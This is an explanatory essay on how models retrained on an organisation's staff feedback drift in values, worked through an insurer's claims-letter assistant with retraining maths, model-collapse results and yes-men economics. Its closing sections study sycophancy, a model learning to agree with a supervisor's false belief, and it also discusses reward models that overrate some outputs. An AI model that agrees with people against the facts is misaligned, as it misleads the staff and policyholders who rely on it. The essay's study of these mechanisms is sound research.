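# Value drift in models repeatedly retrained on an organisation's own staff feedback

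## How an organisation retrains a model on its own staff's feedback

Many organisations use large language models for drafting, research and coding. Some keep training the model after deploying it, partly on feedback from their employees, who correct its drafts, keep some, discard others and occasionally score them. An organisation that logs this feedback can use it to train the next version of the model. Staff then give feedback on the new version's drafts, and the cycle repeats.

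Staff feedback costs little and comes from people who know the work. It is much less clear how repeated retraining on it affects a model's values, meaning what the model endorses, refuses or prioritises. Hardly anyone has studied this inside a working company. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, laboratory experiments and older systems that recommend products, score borrowers or predict illness. Judging how far that evidence applies to an office requires a fairly concrete description of the retraining process.

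### One month at an insurer

A home insurer's claims handlers might use an assistant to draft letters. A handler attaches the claim file and briefly asks the assistant to decline a claim for a slow leak because the policy excludes wear and tear. The assistant returns a draft that explains the exclusion, cites the clause and closes with four sentences on how the policyholder can appeal. The handler can send the draft as it stands, edit it, or reject it and start again. If the claim is large, a team leader has to approve the letter before it goes out. At the end of the month, the insurer retrains the assistant on the log of requests, drafts, edits and decisions.

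The handlers and team leaders are *operators*, employees or contractors who use the model at work and whose reactions go into retraining it. Their corrections, ratings, acceptances and rejections become *operator feedback* once the insurer trains on them. An *accepted output* is any draft that an operator kept or approved, whether or not anyone checked it. The log entry looks the same whether a handler with forty letters to clear by five o'clock read every line or only the name at the top.

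The log could also hold *outcome labels*, which record what happened, such as a policyholder appealing and winning, rather than someone's opinion of the letter. But an appeal takes months and most people never file one, so at the end of the month the insurer has thousands of reactions and almost no outcome labels.

### How a reaction becomes training data

Suppose the handler cuts the four sentences on appeals down to one and sends the letter. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) analyse records of this kind, which contain a request with its context, the model's draft, and the user's final version. They point out that a single edit can provide data for three training methods that researchers usually study separately.

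The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The trainer gives the model a request and a text to imitate, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make it more likely to produce that text. Here the text is the handler's finished letter, with its single sentence on appeals.

Preference optimisation trains on pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better. It adjusts the weights so that the better answer becomes more probable relative to the other. The edited letter counts as the better answer and the original draft as the worse. Misra and colleagues see an advantage in this when users only partly fix a draft, because the edited version is then better than the draft but not good enough for the model to imitate.

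In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come directly from a handler's edits, with drafts that needed more changes scoring lower. It can also come from ratings. If team leaders rate letters from one to five, the insurer can use those ratings to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores outputs in place of the team leaders. A reward model is useful because it can score letters that no team leader has seen, but its errors also affect the training.

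The effect of accepting a draft unchanged depends on the training method. In the formulas of Misra and colleagues, such a draft is an "empty edit", meaning that the draft and the final text are identical. Under supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on its own words. Under preference optimisation, the draft and the final text cancel out, so the letter has no effect. Under reinforcement learning, the draft earns the best possible score because its editing cost is zero. An insurer that leaves the choice of method to a supplier may therefore not know how much a careless acceptance affects the model.

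Rejections are harder to train on because a rejected draft leaves no text to imitate. If the handler asks again and keeps the second attempt, the rejected draft can be used as the worse half of a pair. It can also be used as a low-scoring example for the reward model. When a team leader sends a letter back and the handler rewrites it to suit, the resulting pair records the leader's preference under the handler's name, unless the log shows who requested the change.

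### What holds the model in place

Left to itself, training on a month of letters could pull the model a long way from where it started. Developers usually restrain it with a *reference model*, a frozen earlier version, and a penalty for moving away from it. Misra and colleagues give the result in closed form. Write x for the request, y for a possible letter, c(x, y) for the amount of editing that users would do to it on average, and δ for the strength of the penalty. The best model under their objective then gives each letter a probability proportional to

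π_ref(y | x) · exp(−c(x, y) / δ)

where π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gave it. Letters that need a lot of editing lose probability, and they lose it faster when δ is small.

In an invented example, the assistant has only two ways to end a refusal. It writes the full appeals paragraph 80% of the time, and handlers change ten words of it on average. It writes the single sentence the other 20% of the time, and they change four. Retraining raises the share of short endings from 20% to 31% with a strong penalty (δ = 10), and to 83% with a weak one (δ = 2).

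The insurer must also choose a reference model for next month. Misra and colleagues use the model that wrote the logged drafts, and an insurer that did the same every month would replace its reference model every month. If the handlers' habits stayed the same, five rounds at δ = 10 would then compound to exactly the same result as one round at δ = 2. Each monthly change would look modest, but the short ending would still reach 83%.

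*Low-rank adapters*, usually called LoRA, have made monthly retraining more affordable. The trainer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers, arranged as pairs of thin matrices whose products are added to the original weights. This takes far less computing than retraining the whole model, and removing the adapter restores the original model. Even a small adapter may change the model's behaviour substantially.

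The insurer could use the recipe in Misra and colleagues almost unchanged, but their reasons for trusting it apply less well there. Their theory assumes that users tend to edit towards the ideal answer, which it defines as one needing little editing, so a letter counts as good if its users would leave it alone. They also expect edits to be of reasonable quality because the user "has a stake in solving their own problem". That is reasonable for someone writing their own email, but in a refusal letter the policyholder has the most at stake in the appeals paragraph and edits nothing. Their experiments used simulated users with a hidden preference and measured how well a model could adapt to it. Combining the training methods worked better than using any one of them, but the experiments did not test whether the preference was worth adapting to.

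### Companies that already train on their staff

Meta went furthest in collecting material from its own workforce. In April 2026 it told employees about the Model Capability Initiative, software that would run on work computers in the United States. The software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on a list of approved apps and websites, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*. The company wanted examples of people using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, which its models handled badly. Employees could not opt out on a company laptop, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, though Meta promised not to use the data in performance reviews.

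More than 1,800 employees signed a petition to scrap the programme. Meta then let people switch off the tracking for thirty minutes at a time, and on 22 June it halted the collection after it emerged that employees across the company could read sensitive staff data. The exposed material reportedly included private conversations and performance data (The Next Web, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, 2026). By mid-September the programme was still suspended, though not cancelled, and Meta had indicated that taking part would be optional if it came back. The company had not said whether the data ever trained a model (Business Standard, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, 2026).

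Meta's programme records how employees use their computers, but doesn't ask them to judge a model's outputs. Its stated purpose was to show models how people operate a computer, though a keystroke log might catch someone correcting a model's draft. The programme is therefore evidence that a large employer will turn daily work into training data, but only weak evidence about the insurer's loop. An internal memo from the same period described what would be operator feedback in the full sense. In it, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, pictured a future in which agents do most of the work while employees "direct, review and help them improve", as Platformer quoted it.

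Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal and tax research and owns the Reuters news agency, comes closer. It launched its own language model, Thomson, in August 2026. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026), a company account by a senior director of its research team, describes how the company used staff judgement to build the model. Senior lawyers worked full-time for months writing rubrics, which list what a correct answer to a hard legal question must contain. Qualified lawyers spent thousands of hours choosing between model outputs, and SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, adds that these comparisons were blind. Thousands of experts inside the company also used the model for their own work and reported where it failed. Thomson Reuters says it does not train the model on customers' data.

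Thomson's process still differs considerably from the insurer's. Its lawyers judged outputs as an assigned task, against written criteria, and the company continuously checked how well they agreed with one another. Kardos-Nyheim does not describe the company routinely retraining on whatever staff accept. The precautions guarded against disagreement among experts. In one test he cites, three legal experts scored the same answers on a ten-point scale and differed by nearly two points on average. He argues that a model trained on such scores at face value learns an average of several incompatible standards. An insurer that pools the approvals of a dozen team leaders without comparing them has the same problem, and the team that sends the most letters also has the most influence on the model.

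Few organisations could afford to copy the precautions. Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, said in an interview that the final training run cost under $450,000 and the whole two-year effort about $40 million, including people and infrastructure (Lorica, 2026, *What I learned from companies training their own models*). Because computing is cheap and expert attention is expensive, the reactions staff already produce are a tempting substitute for that attention.

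However, these companies also replace the base model, which discards whatever earlier rounds of training did to the weights. Thomson Reuters has changed the underlying model many times, Kardos-Nyheim writes, and the software company C3 AI has repeated its own training process across five generations of base models, according to Lorica. The log remains, so anything the old model put into the staff's letters can return through the stored data. Cursor, which retrains its coding assistant, and Google, which has an in-house version of its Gemini model, are further cases.

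### What counts as value drift

*Value drift* is a lasting change, across retraining rounds, in what a model endorses, refuses or prioritises, as measured by its behaviour. This definition applies whether or not a model has values in some deeper sense. The insurer could give every monthly version the same 500 old claim files and count how many refusals explain the right to appeal. If the count falls from 480 to 300 over a year and stays there, the assistant's priorities have changed.

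A model can also get worse at some tasks. Training on a narrow kind of text tends to overwrite other abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Lorica reports that Thomson Reuters' first experiments with low-rank adapters improved the target tasks while other capabilities deteriorated. In the insurer's case, a direct request helps to distinguish a lost ability from a changed priority. If the assistant writes a correct appeals paragraph when a handler asks for one but leaves it out otherwise, the skill is intact and the priority has changed. The distinction is not always that clear, because specialised training can also erode the ability to follow instructions. Kardos-Nyheim cites a 2024 study by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan which found that this accounts for much of what is lost. An assistant that ignores a standing instruction to mention appeals may have lost that ability, or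 may now give the instruction less weight, and counting the letters that omit appeals is not enough to show which.

A change in a model's values is customisation rather than drift when the organisation decided on it. Thomson Reuters, for example, deliberately shifted its base model's values, including journalistic objectivity, by preference optimisation towards a constitution written before training began, according to *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance*, a summary of the company's technical paper. If the insurer's management decides, with its lawyers' agreement, to cut the paragraph on appeals in refusals to one sentence, that is customisation. It is drift if the paragraph shrinks only because busy handlers kept trimming it, even though the change to the model may be identical. Most real cases will be a mixture of the two. A company that trains on staff edits to get its house style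 has approved the style, but has probably not thought about what else the edits contain.

Models also shift within a single conversation. A handler who argues long enough may get the assistant to say that a doubtful refusal was justified, but the next conversation starts from the same weights as before. This counts as value drift only if the exchange enters the training log and the retrained model shows the same leniency in new conversations.

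Drift has three suspected causes, which can operate at once. First, handlers whose bonus depends on letters cleared per day may accept and edit drafts with speed in mind, and that preference will enter the training data through the log. Second, if success is measured by a team leader's approval, training may favour drafts that suit the team leader, even to the point of *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering a person against the facts or sound judgement. Third, even without these pressures, handlers start from the assistant's wording and leave much of it unchanged, so each month's training data already contains much of the previous month's model output. Researchers call a deployed model's influence on the data later used to train and evaluate it *performativity*, and have described it mathematically.

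## Mathematical models of repeated retraining

The mathematics of retraining began with systems that make predictions. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes default more likely, so next year's data appear to confirm the forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) presents a general theory of such loops, and later work on language models uses much of its vocabulary.

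### Data that depend on the model

The theory starts from a *distribution map*, a rule that assigns to each possible model the data that would result from deploying it. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model is in use. With a distribution map, each new model is fitted to data that resulted from deploying the previous one. Perdomo and colleagues call this retraining procedure repeated risk minimisation, where "risk" means average error.

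A model is a *performatively stable point* if retraining it on the data it influences leaves it unchanged. This can differ from the performative optimum, the model with the lowest error once its influence on the data is counted. *Performative Prediction* illustrates the difference with a coin, slightly simplified here. The coin lands heads with probability 0.5 + s + ρθ, where s is the coin's own lean towards heads, θ is the lean a forecaster announces and ρ is the strength of the forecast's influence. With s = 0.2 and ρ = 0.25, a forecaster who starts at zero and refits after each long run of tosses announces 0.2, then 0.25, then 0.2625, and settles at s / (1 − ρ), about 0.27, which matches the coin's actual lean. The optimum is to announce s / (1 − 2ρ) = 0.4, even though the coin's lean is then only 0.3. This gives a lower squared error because announcing a stronger lean makes the coin more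 lopsided and therefore easier to predict. The office equivalent would be an assistant that scores well because it has made its operators easier to please.

Retraining reaches a stable point if the data changes gradually as the model changes, the error function is smooth, and the function curves upwards strongly enough to have one sharp minimum (strong convexity). The loop converges whenever ρ is smaller than the curvature divided by the smoothness constant, where ρ is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. Each round then shrinks the remaining distance to the stable point by at least a fixed factor, and the stable point lies close to the optimum.

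Perdomo and colleagues construct an example for each condition they remove, showing that retraining can then fail to settle. In the simplest example, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever. Team leaders who penalise long letters one month and curt ones the next could produce a milder version of this alternation.

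All this covers weak influence. An assistant that writes the first draft of every letter has a strong one.

### What survives when the model's influence is strong

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, splits the feedback into two parts. The *stable signal*, s, is the part that does not depend on which model is deployed. The rest is the previous model's prediction, f(t), multiplied by ρ. The next round's feedback is therefore s + ρ f(t) on average.

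The trainer picks the new prediction f that minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large predictions:

(f − s − ρ f(t))² + δ f²

Setting the slope to zero gives (1 + δ) f = s + ρ f(t), so each round of retraining produces

f(t+1) = (s + ρ f(t)) / (1 + δ)

If the loop settles, f(t+1) equals f(t), so the limit is s / (1 + δ − ρ). Each round multiplies the distance from that limit by ρ / (1 + δ), so the loop converges from any starting point exactly when |ρ| < 1 + δ. A trainer can therefore raise δ enough to make the loop converge even when the influence is very strong.

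In the example of the insurer's refusal letters, f is the extra score the model gives a letter for keeping its section on appeals short. Handlers slightly prefer short endings because they clear the queue, so s = 0.1. They also keep most of what the assistant drafts, so ρ = 0.8. If there is no penalty and the model starts out neutral, f is 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244 after the first three rounds and approaches 0.5, which is five times the handlers' small, constant bias.

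With δ = 0.5 the limit falls to about 0.14. But the penalty shrinks everything the handlers steadily reward. Suppose they also reward letters that cite the right clause, with s = 0.4:

| What handlers reward | Strength in the feedback (s) | Limit, δ = 0 | Limit, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing the right clause | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| A short section on appeals | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

The bias is a quarter the size of the genuine quality in every column. Hardt makes the same point more generally, saying that retraining recovers the direction of the stable signal, meaning the ranking of alternatives, but not its absolute size.

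Hardt reads this optimistically. If clicks on a platform depend 90% on the model's own ranking and 10% on the quality of the items, repeated retraining eventually settles on quality. But the algebra holds for any stable signal, such as a bonus for letters cleared per day that stays the same every month, whichever version of the assistant is running. Retraining may therefore converge on the bonus, so convergence is not evidence that the model's values are good.

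The effect of the starting point fades with repeated retraining. Suppose the supplier had trained the assistant to favour a full appeals paragraph, so that f starts at −0.5. Without a penalty, f moves to −0.3, −0.14, −0.01 and 0.09 over the first four rounds, and its limit is still 0.5. The contraction therefore removes good initial biases as well as bad ones.

Hardt's penalty pulls predictions towards zero, whereas developers usually pull them towards those of a reference model. With a frozen reference model whose score is r, the limit becomes (s + δr) / (1 + δ − ρ). If r = −0.5 and δ = 0.5, that is about −0.21, so the assistant still favours the full paragraph, but less than half as strongly as before. The frozen model acts as a second stable signal. However, if the insurer replaces the reference every month, the limit returns to s / (1 − ρ) = 0.5 for any δ.

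Hardt also allows influence to differ from one matter to another. Handlers may check the cited clause with some care (ρ = 0.5) and skim the appeals section (ρ = 0.9). Without a penalty, the limits are 0.8 for the right clause and 1.0 for the short ending, so the bias towards short endings overtakes a quality that handlers reward four times as much. With δ = 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.17. In this mathematical model, drift is worst in whatever handlers read least. The penalty improves the balance in this case because it cuts most where the retrained model's influence is strongest.

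An organisation could work out both ρ and s from the scores of three consecutive versions. In the first example, the score rose by 0.08 and then by 0.064. The second rise divided by the first is 0.8, which equals ρ / (1 + δ). Subtracting 0.8 times one version's score from the next version's leaves 0.1, which equals s / (1 + δ). By the third month, the insurer could in principle forecast where its loop is heading. The method fails if handlers' habits or incentives change between rounds, and it can't separate the part of s that reflects good judgement from the part that reflects the bonus.

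### Training on a mixture of human and generated text

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose a share ρ of the training text comes from the previous version and the rest is fresh text from a fixed, high-quality source. With unlimited data and perfect training, the new model reproduces the mixture:

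P(t+1) = (1 − ρ) P* + ρ P(t)

where P* is the fresh source. The gap between the model and P* shrinks by a factor of ρ each round. Even if 90% of the text is generated, the gap halves in about seven rounds. The fresh share can even shrink over time, provided that the shares add up to infinity over an endless run.

However, organisations seldom throw data away. If each round adds fresh and generated text to a pool that keeps everything, the gap closes much more slowly. When a tenth of each addition is fresh, the gap shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds raised to the power −0.1, so halving it late in the process takes roughly a thousand times as many rounds. An archive of old letters therefore delays both a new bias and its correction once the insurer notices.

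The source of new text matters as much here as the bonus did above, because if the only new text is what handlers type into drafts in a hurry, P* is that hurried writing.

When ρ = 1 and there is no fresh text, Hardt's idealised model does not change. Real models deteriorate, which researchers call *model collapse*. One cause is limited samples. A phrase that appears in one letter in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a thousand letters. If it is absent, a model that copies the sample exactly will never write it, so it cannot return in later rounds. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes the result in language models as rising probability for frequent tokens and fewer distinct word sequences, sometimes after only a few rounds. In the limit, a loop with no real data produces only a single output. When real and generated text are mixed, the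 safe proportion of generated text depends on the task.

Checking the text before training on it can prevent this. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on ten million unchecked arithmetic examples did worse than the model that generated them, despite having fifty times as much training data. When the examples were selected for correctness, the new model overtook the generator even though the selection was not very accurate, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect.

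The insurer's handlers do a check of this kind whenever they accept or reject a draft. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses the long-term effect of such checks in linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relationship. Filtering helps at first because it removes noise. Over many rounds, though, the model converges on the verifier's own beliefs, and a stricter verifier changes only how fast this happens. In an image experiment, a model trained on just 500 handwritten digits, then retrained for 40 rounds on its own filtered output, drew digits about as clear as those of a model trained on all 60,000, while the unfiltered version degenerated. Whether an office gets the same benefit depends on whether its operators know more than the assistant about the matter they are judging. A handler may know the policies better than the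 assistant does and still be a worse judge of how much a policyholder needs to hear about appeals.

### When people choose what the model learns from

Choosing a preferred letter, unlike filtering for correct digits, often has no right answer. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse this case in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their model, a generator produces K outputs, a person picks one with a probability that rises with its "reward" (how much people like it), and the next generator trains on the picks. They prove that the average reward rises each round by an amount that depends on how much the outputs still differ in reward. Eventually these differences vanish and only the best-liked outputs remain.

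A mild preference is enough. Suppose the assistant offers two drafts each time, 20% of its drafts have a short ending, and handlers choose the short one in 60% of mixed pairs. If p is the current share of short endings, retraining on the choices gives

p + 0.2 p(1 − p)

The share rises to 23% after one round, 73% after twelve and 97% after twenty-four, even though no handler favoured short endings by more than three to two.

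Adding outside data stops this. If 60% of each month's training text comes from the original distribution, in which 20% of endings are short, the share of short endings settles at about 22%. If only 10% does, it settles at about 62%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop stays within a fixed distance of the reference data when that data makes up more than 1 − 1/K of the training text, where K is the number of drafts to choose from. The threshold is half for two drafts and three quarters for four. These are large shares for an organisation that chose staff feedback because it is cheap. Smaller shares still help, as the 10% example shows, but the proof doesn't cover them.

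Their experiments used small pictures in ten classes. When the selection rule favoured aeroplanes, the generator came to produce almost nothing else within ten rounds. A second rule, more relevant to an office, favoured whichever pictures an automatic classifier was most confident about. It didn't prefer any class, but the classes' shares of the output still drifted far apart because some classes were easier to recognise. Handlers who approve the letters they can assess quickly might create a bias in the same way without intending to. When two thirds of the training pictures were real, the shares stayed roughly equal.

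Later papers relax the assumption that everyone has the same fixed taste. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) allows raters to disagree and to be inconsistent. Without reference data, the loop still converges, but if two outcomes are almost equally popular, only one survives, and a tiny change in taste decides which. A share of reference data above 1 − 1/K removes this sensitivity. Sabotage is harder to correct. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data failed to protect a generator from people who deliberately selected the wrong outputs.

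The choice of what to keep also affects how quickly variety disappears. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) compares filters with the ways people copy one another. Keeping a random half has no measurable effect. Keeping the highest-scoring outputs reduces variety even as average quality improves. Keeping the most typical outputs is worse than choosing at random, and a handler who approves any letter that looks normal does something close to this.

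The insurer also has two layers of selection, since team leaders approve the larger claims. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar arrangement, in which a model's owner selects outputs for training and the public then selects among what the new model produces. If the two groups share any favourites, only those survive; otherwise the owner determines the range and the public chooses within it. The first result should carry over to handlers and team leaders, but the second depends on the new model being trained between the two selections. At the insurer both selections come before training, so if each multiplies a letter's chances of entering the data, their order makes no difference and the letter with the best combined score wins. A team leader would then prevail by having stronger preferences or by reviewing more letters.

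Retraining the reward model can also cause drift. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) study a developer who keeps retraining the reward model on the language model's latest outputs. Training pushes the language model towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Those outputs then dominate the reward model's next training set, which in their analysis can reinforce the error. Standard methods ignore the effect of current outputs on later reward models. In their small simulations, the danger was greatest when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

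### When staff learn from the model too

Operators' tastes may change as they work with the assistant. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let the selectors' preferences move slightly towards the model's average output each round. Without outside data, an output that starts with a large enough advantage takes over, and the selectors come to prefer it. In the paper's picture experiment, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds when the selectors initially preferred them. The same system moved towards cats when the selectors initially preferred cats. With 90% real pictures, both versions stayed near an even mix.

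They prove that enough outside data leads to one outcome regardless of the start. With the settings of their own experiment, the proof's condition would permit only about one generated picture in ten billion, yet the experiment was stable with one in ten. The theorem therefore shows that a safe proportion exists but gives almost no guidance on what it is. Wei and colleagues report a more practical result. They chose outside pictures to protect four rare classes, which kept each class above 8% of output with a third of the training data from outside, whereas an even mix failed to do so with half.

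A related conclusion appeared in organisational theory long before language models. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated 50 people and an organisational "code", the shared beliefs contained in an organisation's rules and procedures. Reality consisted of 30 yes-or-no facts, which nobody observed directly. In every period, each person adopted some of the code's beliefs, and the code adopted the majority beliefs of the people who were right more often than it was. March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting.

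The people and the code always ended up with the same beliefs, but those beliefs were not necessarily true. When people adopted the code's beliefs quickly, agreement came sooner but the final level of knowledge was lower, because the code could learn only from people whose beliefs differed from its own. Knowledge was highest when the code learned fast and the people learned slowly. If the assistant corresponds to the code, frequent retraining does little harm as long as handlers keep their own judgement. The damage comes from handlers who quickly start to think and write like the assistant.

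Newcomers helped where people adopted the code quickly. They knew less than the people they replaced, but they disagreed with the code more often and were sometimes right. March also let the facts change over time. Without staff turnover, the code's accuracy rose and then fell back to chance, because once everyone agreed, nobody could notice that the facts had changed. Replacing a tenth of the staff each period prevented the decline. The benefit would be smaller if recruits already shared the code's beliefs, as they might after learning the job from the assistant.

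March's organisation can somehow identify the people who are right more often than its code, an advantage the insurer lacks because it has too few outcome labels to tell which handlers those are.

### Where real fine-tuning departs from the theory

These models can help identify what pushes a retraining loop in one direction or another, although this depends on assumptions that do not hold for fine-tuning. None of them describes an office closely enough to predict how far an assistant will drift by a given month.

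Most of the proofs assume that each round fits unlimited data perfectly. Perdomo and colleagues also prove a version for finite samples, but the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with the number of features in the data. A month of letters and a brief run with a low-rank adapter fall far short of these conditions. Practice can differ from theory in direction as well as speed. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), models retrained on their own reward-filtered solutions to maths problems first improved and then got worse when the amount of data stayed the same each round, as it about does in an insurer's monthly log. Increasing the amount every round mostly avoided the decline.

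Neural networks also lack the single sharp minimum that the convergence theorem needs, so two training runs on the same log can end in different places. Conditions change too, as staff leave, bonuses change and suppliers replace base models. In Hardt's results for changing conditions, the effect of the starting point still fades as long as the model's influence stays below the threshold, but the model may have no fixed limit to approach. A log may also contain text from several assistants. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) analyses models that train on one another's selected outputs, where more human selection for one model can affect the alignment of the others.

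Handlers usually edit a single draft rather than choose among several independent ones. An edit can add wording that the assistant would never have produced, so the edited draft is partly outside data, which should slow the narrowing that Ferbach and colleagues predict. But it is less independent of the assistant than a letter written from scratch, because the handler edits with the assistant's draft in view.

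The most important omission from these formulas, where values are concerned, is generalisation. They track how often a model produces a particular output, and most adjust each output or context separately. In a language model, the same weights produce refusal letters, summaries and advice to a new employee. Training it to shorten one paragraph may change only that paragraph, or it may make the model less attentive to policyholders in general. The formulas have no term for that difference, and only experiments on actual language models can measure it.

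## How biased approval becomes agreement with the person in charge

The formulas for repeated retraining take what staff reward as given, without modelling why they reward it. A handler at the insurer may send a draft unchanged because it is correct, because the team leader would like it, out of habit, or without reading it. Motives that vary at random mostly cancel out over thousands of letters, but a motive that always favours the same kind of letter becomes part of the stable signal that retraining recovers. The wish to agree with whoever judges the work is one such motive, and economists were modelling it in employees long before language models existed.

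### How often staff approve output unread

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). Among those who used AI at work, 66% admitted having relied on its output without evaluating it (24% rarely and 42% at least sometimes), and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

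These percentages are shares of people, whereas a retraining log has an entry for each letter. The 66% would include a handler who skipped one check all year as well as one who never checks. Most respondents were also using public chatbots, and only 18% of those who used AI at work had a system that their organisation had built or customised. The survey therefore shows that unchecked acceptance is common, but an insurer couldn't use it to estimate what share of its own approvals followed a real check.

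Workers who reported more strain also reported more careless use, with a correlation of 0.31. This does not establish that strain caused the carelessness, but if it did, unread approvals would be concentrated in the busiest weeks and the most stretched teams.

Careless approval does not by itself create a preference for agreement. Suppose handlers choose between a draft that goes along with their mistaken request and one that corrects it, and attentive handlers choose the agreeable draft 73% of the time. If 40% of all choices are made at random, the overall figure falls to 64%. Random choices weaken the bias without reversing it, so the bias has to come from judgements that people actually make.

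### Why staff tell supervisors what they already think

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) analyses firms that have no objective measure of an employee's work and so rely on a supervisor's opinion. The economist Robin Hanson describes the basic model in a blog post, *Why Yes Men*. A boss wants to know some quantity, which an employee can estimate more accurately by working harder. The boss has a rougher estimate, and nobody will ever learn the true value, so the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own figure. This encourages effort, since a careful employee will tend to land near a boss who is roughly right, but it also rewards the employee for finding out what the boss thinks.

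An invented example shows how much this can distort a report. A handler and a team leader each estimate the cost of repairing a leak, and the leader's errors are typically twice the size of the handler's. The handler also has a hint of the leader's figure, which is typically about as far from that figure as the figure is from the true cost. To estimate the cost as accurately as possible, the handler should give the hint 11% of the weight, but to match the leader, the handler should give it 56%. If the handler knows the leader's figure exactly, the best way to match it is to repeat it, and then the leader learns nothing from the report.

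Stronger incentives therefore increase both effort and conformity. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its employees honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) dispute this trade-off in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showing that an optimally designed contract can get both effort and truthful reports from the same worker. A plain bonus for approved letters looks much more like the arrangement that worried Prendergast than like such a contract.

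Hanson objects that a sensible boss in the model would hide any opinion until the employee had reported, whereas real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. He suggests that senior managers judge these bosses partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. Prendergast and Topel, in *Favoritism in Organizations*, also warn that monitoring supervisors' decisions directly can create yes-men. An insurer that audited its team leaders by asking a senior manager whether their approvals looked right could turn the team leaders into yes-men to that manager.

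There is good field evidence that employees do this. De Janvry, He and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, ran an experiment with 3,785 graduates on two-year contracts in Chinese townships. Each graduate had two supervisors, and the researchers randomly chose which one would write the evaluation that counted towards a permanent job. They told some graduates which supervisor they had chosen, left the others uncertain until the end of the year, and told none of the supervisors.

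When graduates knew which supervisor would evaluate them, that supervisor rated them 0.24 standard deviations higher than the other supervisor did. When they did not know, the two supervisors' ratings did not differ significantly. Keeping the evaluator secret also improved the graduates' work. Colleagues, whose opinions had no effect on promotion, rated the graduates who did not know their evaluator 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who did, about the same as the gap between people with four-year and three-year degrees.

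Flattery explains at most part of the result. The graduates who knew their evaluator worked harder on the tasks that this supervisor assigned, and the evidence that they also curried favour in unproductive ways is only suggestive. The stakes were unusually high, since a permanent civil service job depended on the rating. Still, the design isolates the part of the ratings that came purely from the graduates knowing whom to please. A claims handler who knows which team leader will see a letter may edit it beforehand to suit that leader's taste, and the edit then enters the training log even if the leader changes nothing.

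An assistant can learn to agree with the leader without being paid or intending to please anyone. Training makes approved outputs more likely, so if drafts that match the leader's view win approval more often, the assistant will produce more of them. The rough counterpart of Prendergast's incentive strength is *optimisation strength*, η, which sets how hard training pushes the model towards high scores. A higher η strengthens everything that approval rewards, including skill and conformity.

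### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the conditions under which this happens. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model against human preferences. They consider requests that imply a false belief. For example, a handler might write "decline this, slow leaks are always excluded" about a policy that covers them. An answer either agrees with the belief (A = 1) or corrects it (A = 0), and the model's sycophancy is its average probability of agreeing across such requests.

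The ideal result of training follows the earlier formula for learning from edits, with the reward r in place of the negative editing cost and η in place of 1/δ. In effect, training multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a weight of exp(η r), then rescales the results to add up to 1. From this, Shapira and colleagues derive an exact expression for how far agreement moves:

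change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(η r)) / E[exp(η r)]

The covariance and the average (E) are both taken over the answers the reference model would give. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to have more than the average weight. Training therefore increases sycophancy exactly when agreeing answers are over-represented among the high-reward answers the reference model could already give, so it need not teach the model anything new about flattery.

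When η is small, the condition for agreement to rise reduces to a positive *mean reward gap*. This gap is the average reward for answers that agree with the person in charge minus the average reward for answers that correct them.

Under stronger optimisation, average scores can mislead because a few exceptional answers may dominate. Suppose every agreeing letter scores 1, while nine in ten correcting letters score 0 and the tenth, which explains the mistake unusually well, scores 5. The agreeing letters have the higher average, 1 against 0.5, and weak optimisation (η = 0.1) favours them. At η = 0.5, the exceptional letters carry enough weight that training favours correction. The reverse can happen too, so an organisation that measured only the difference in averages could wrongly predict which kind of letter training would favour.

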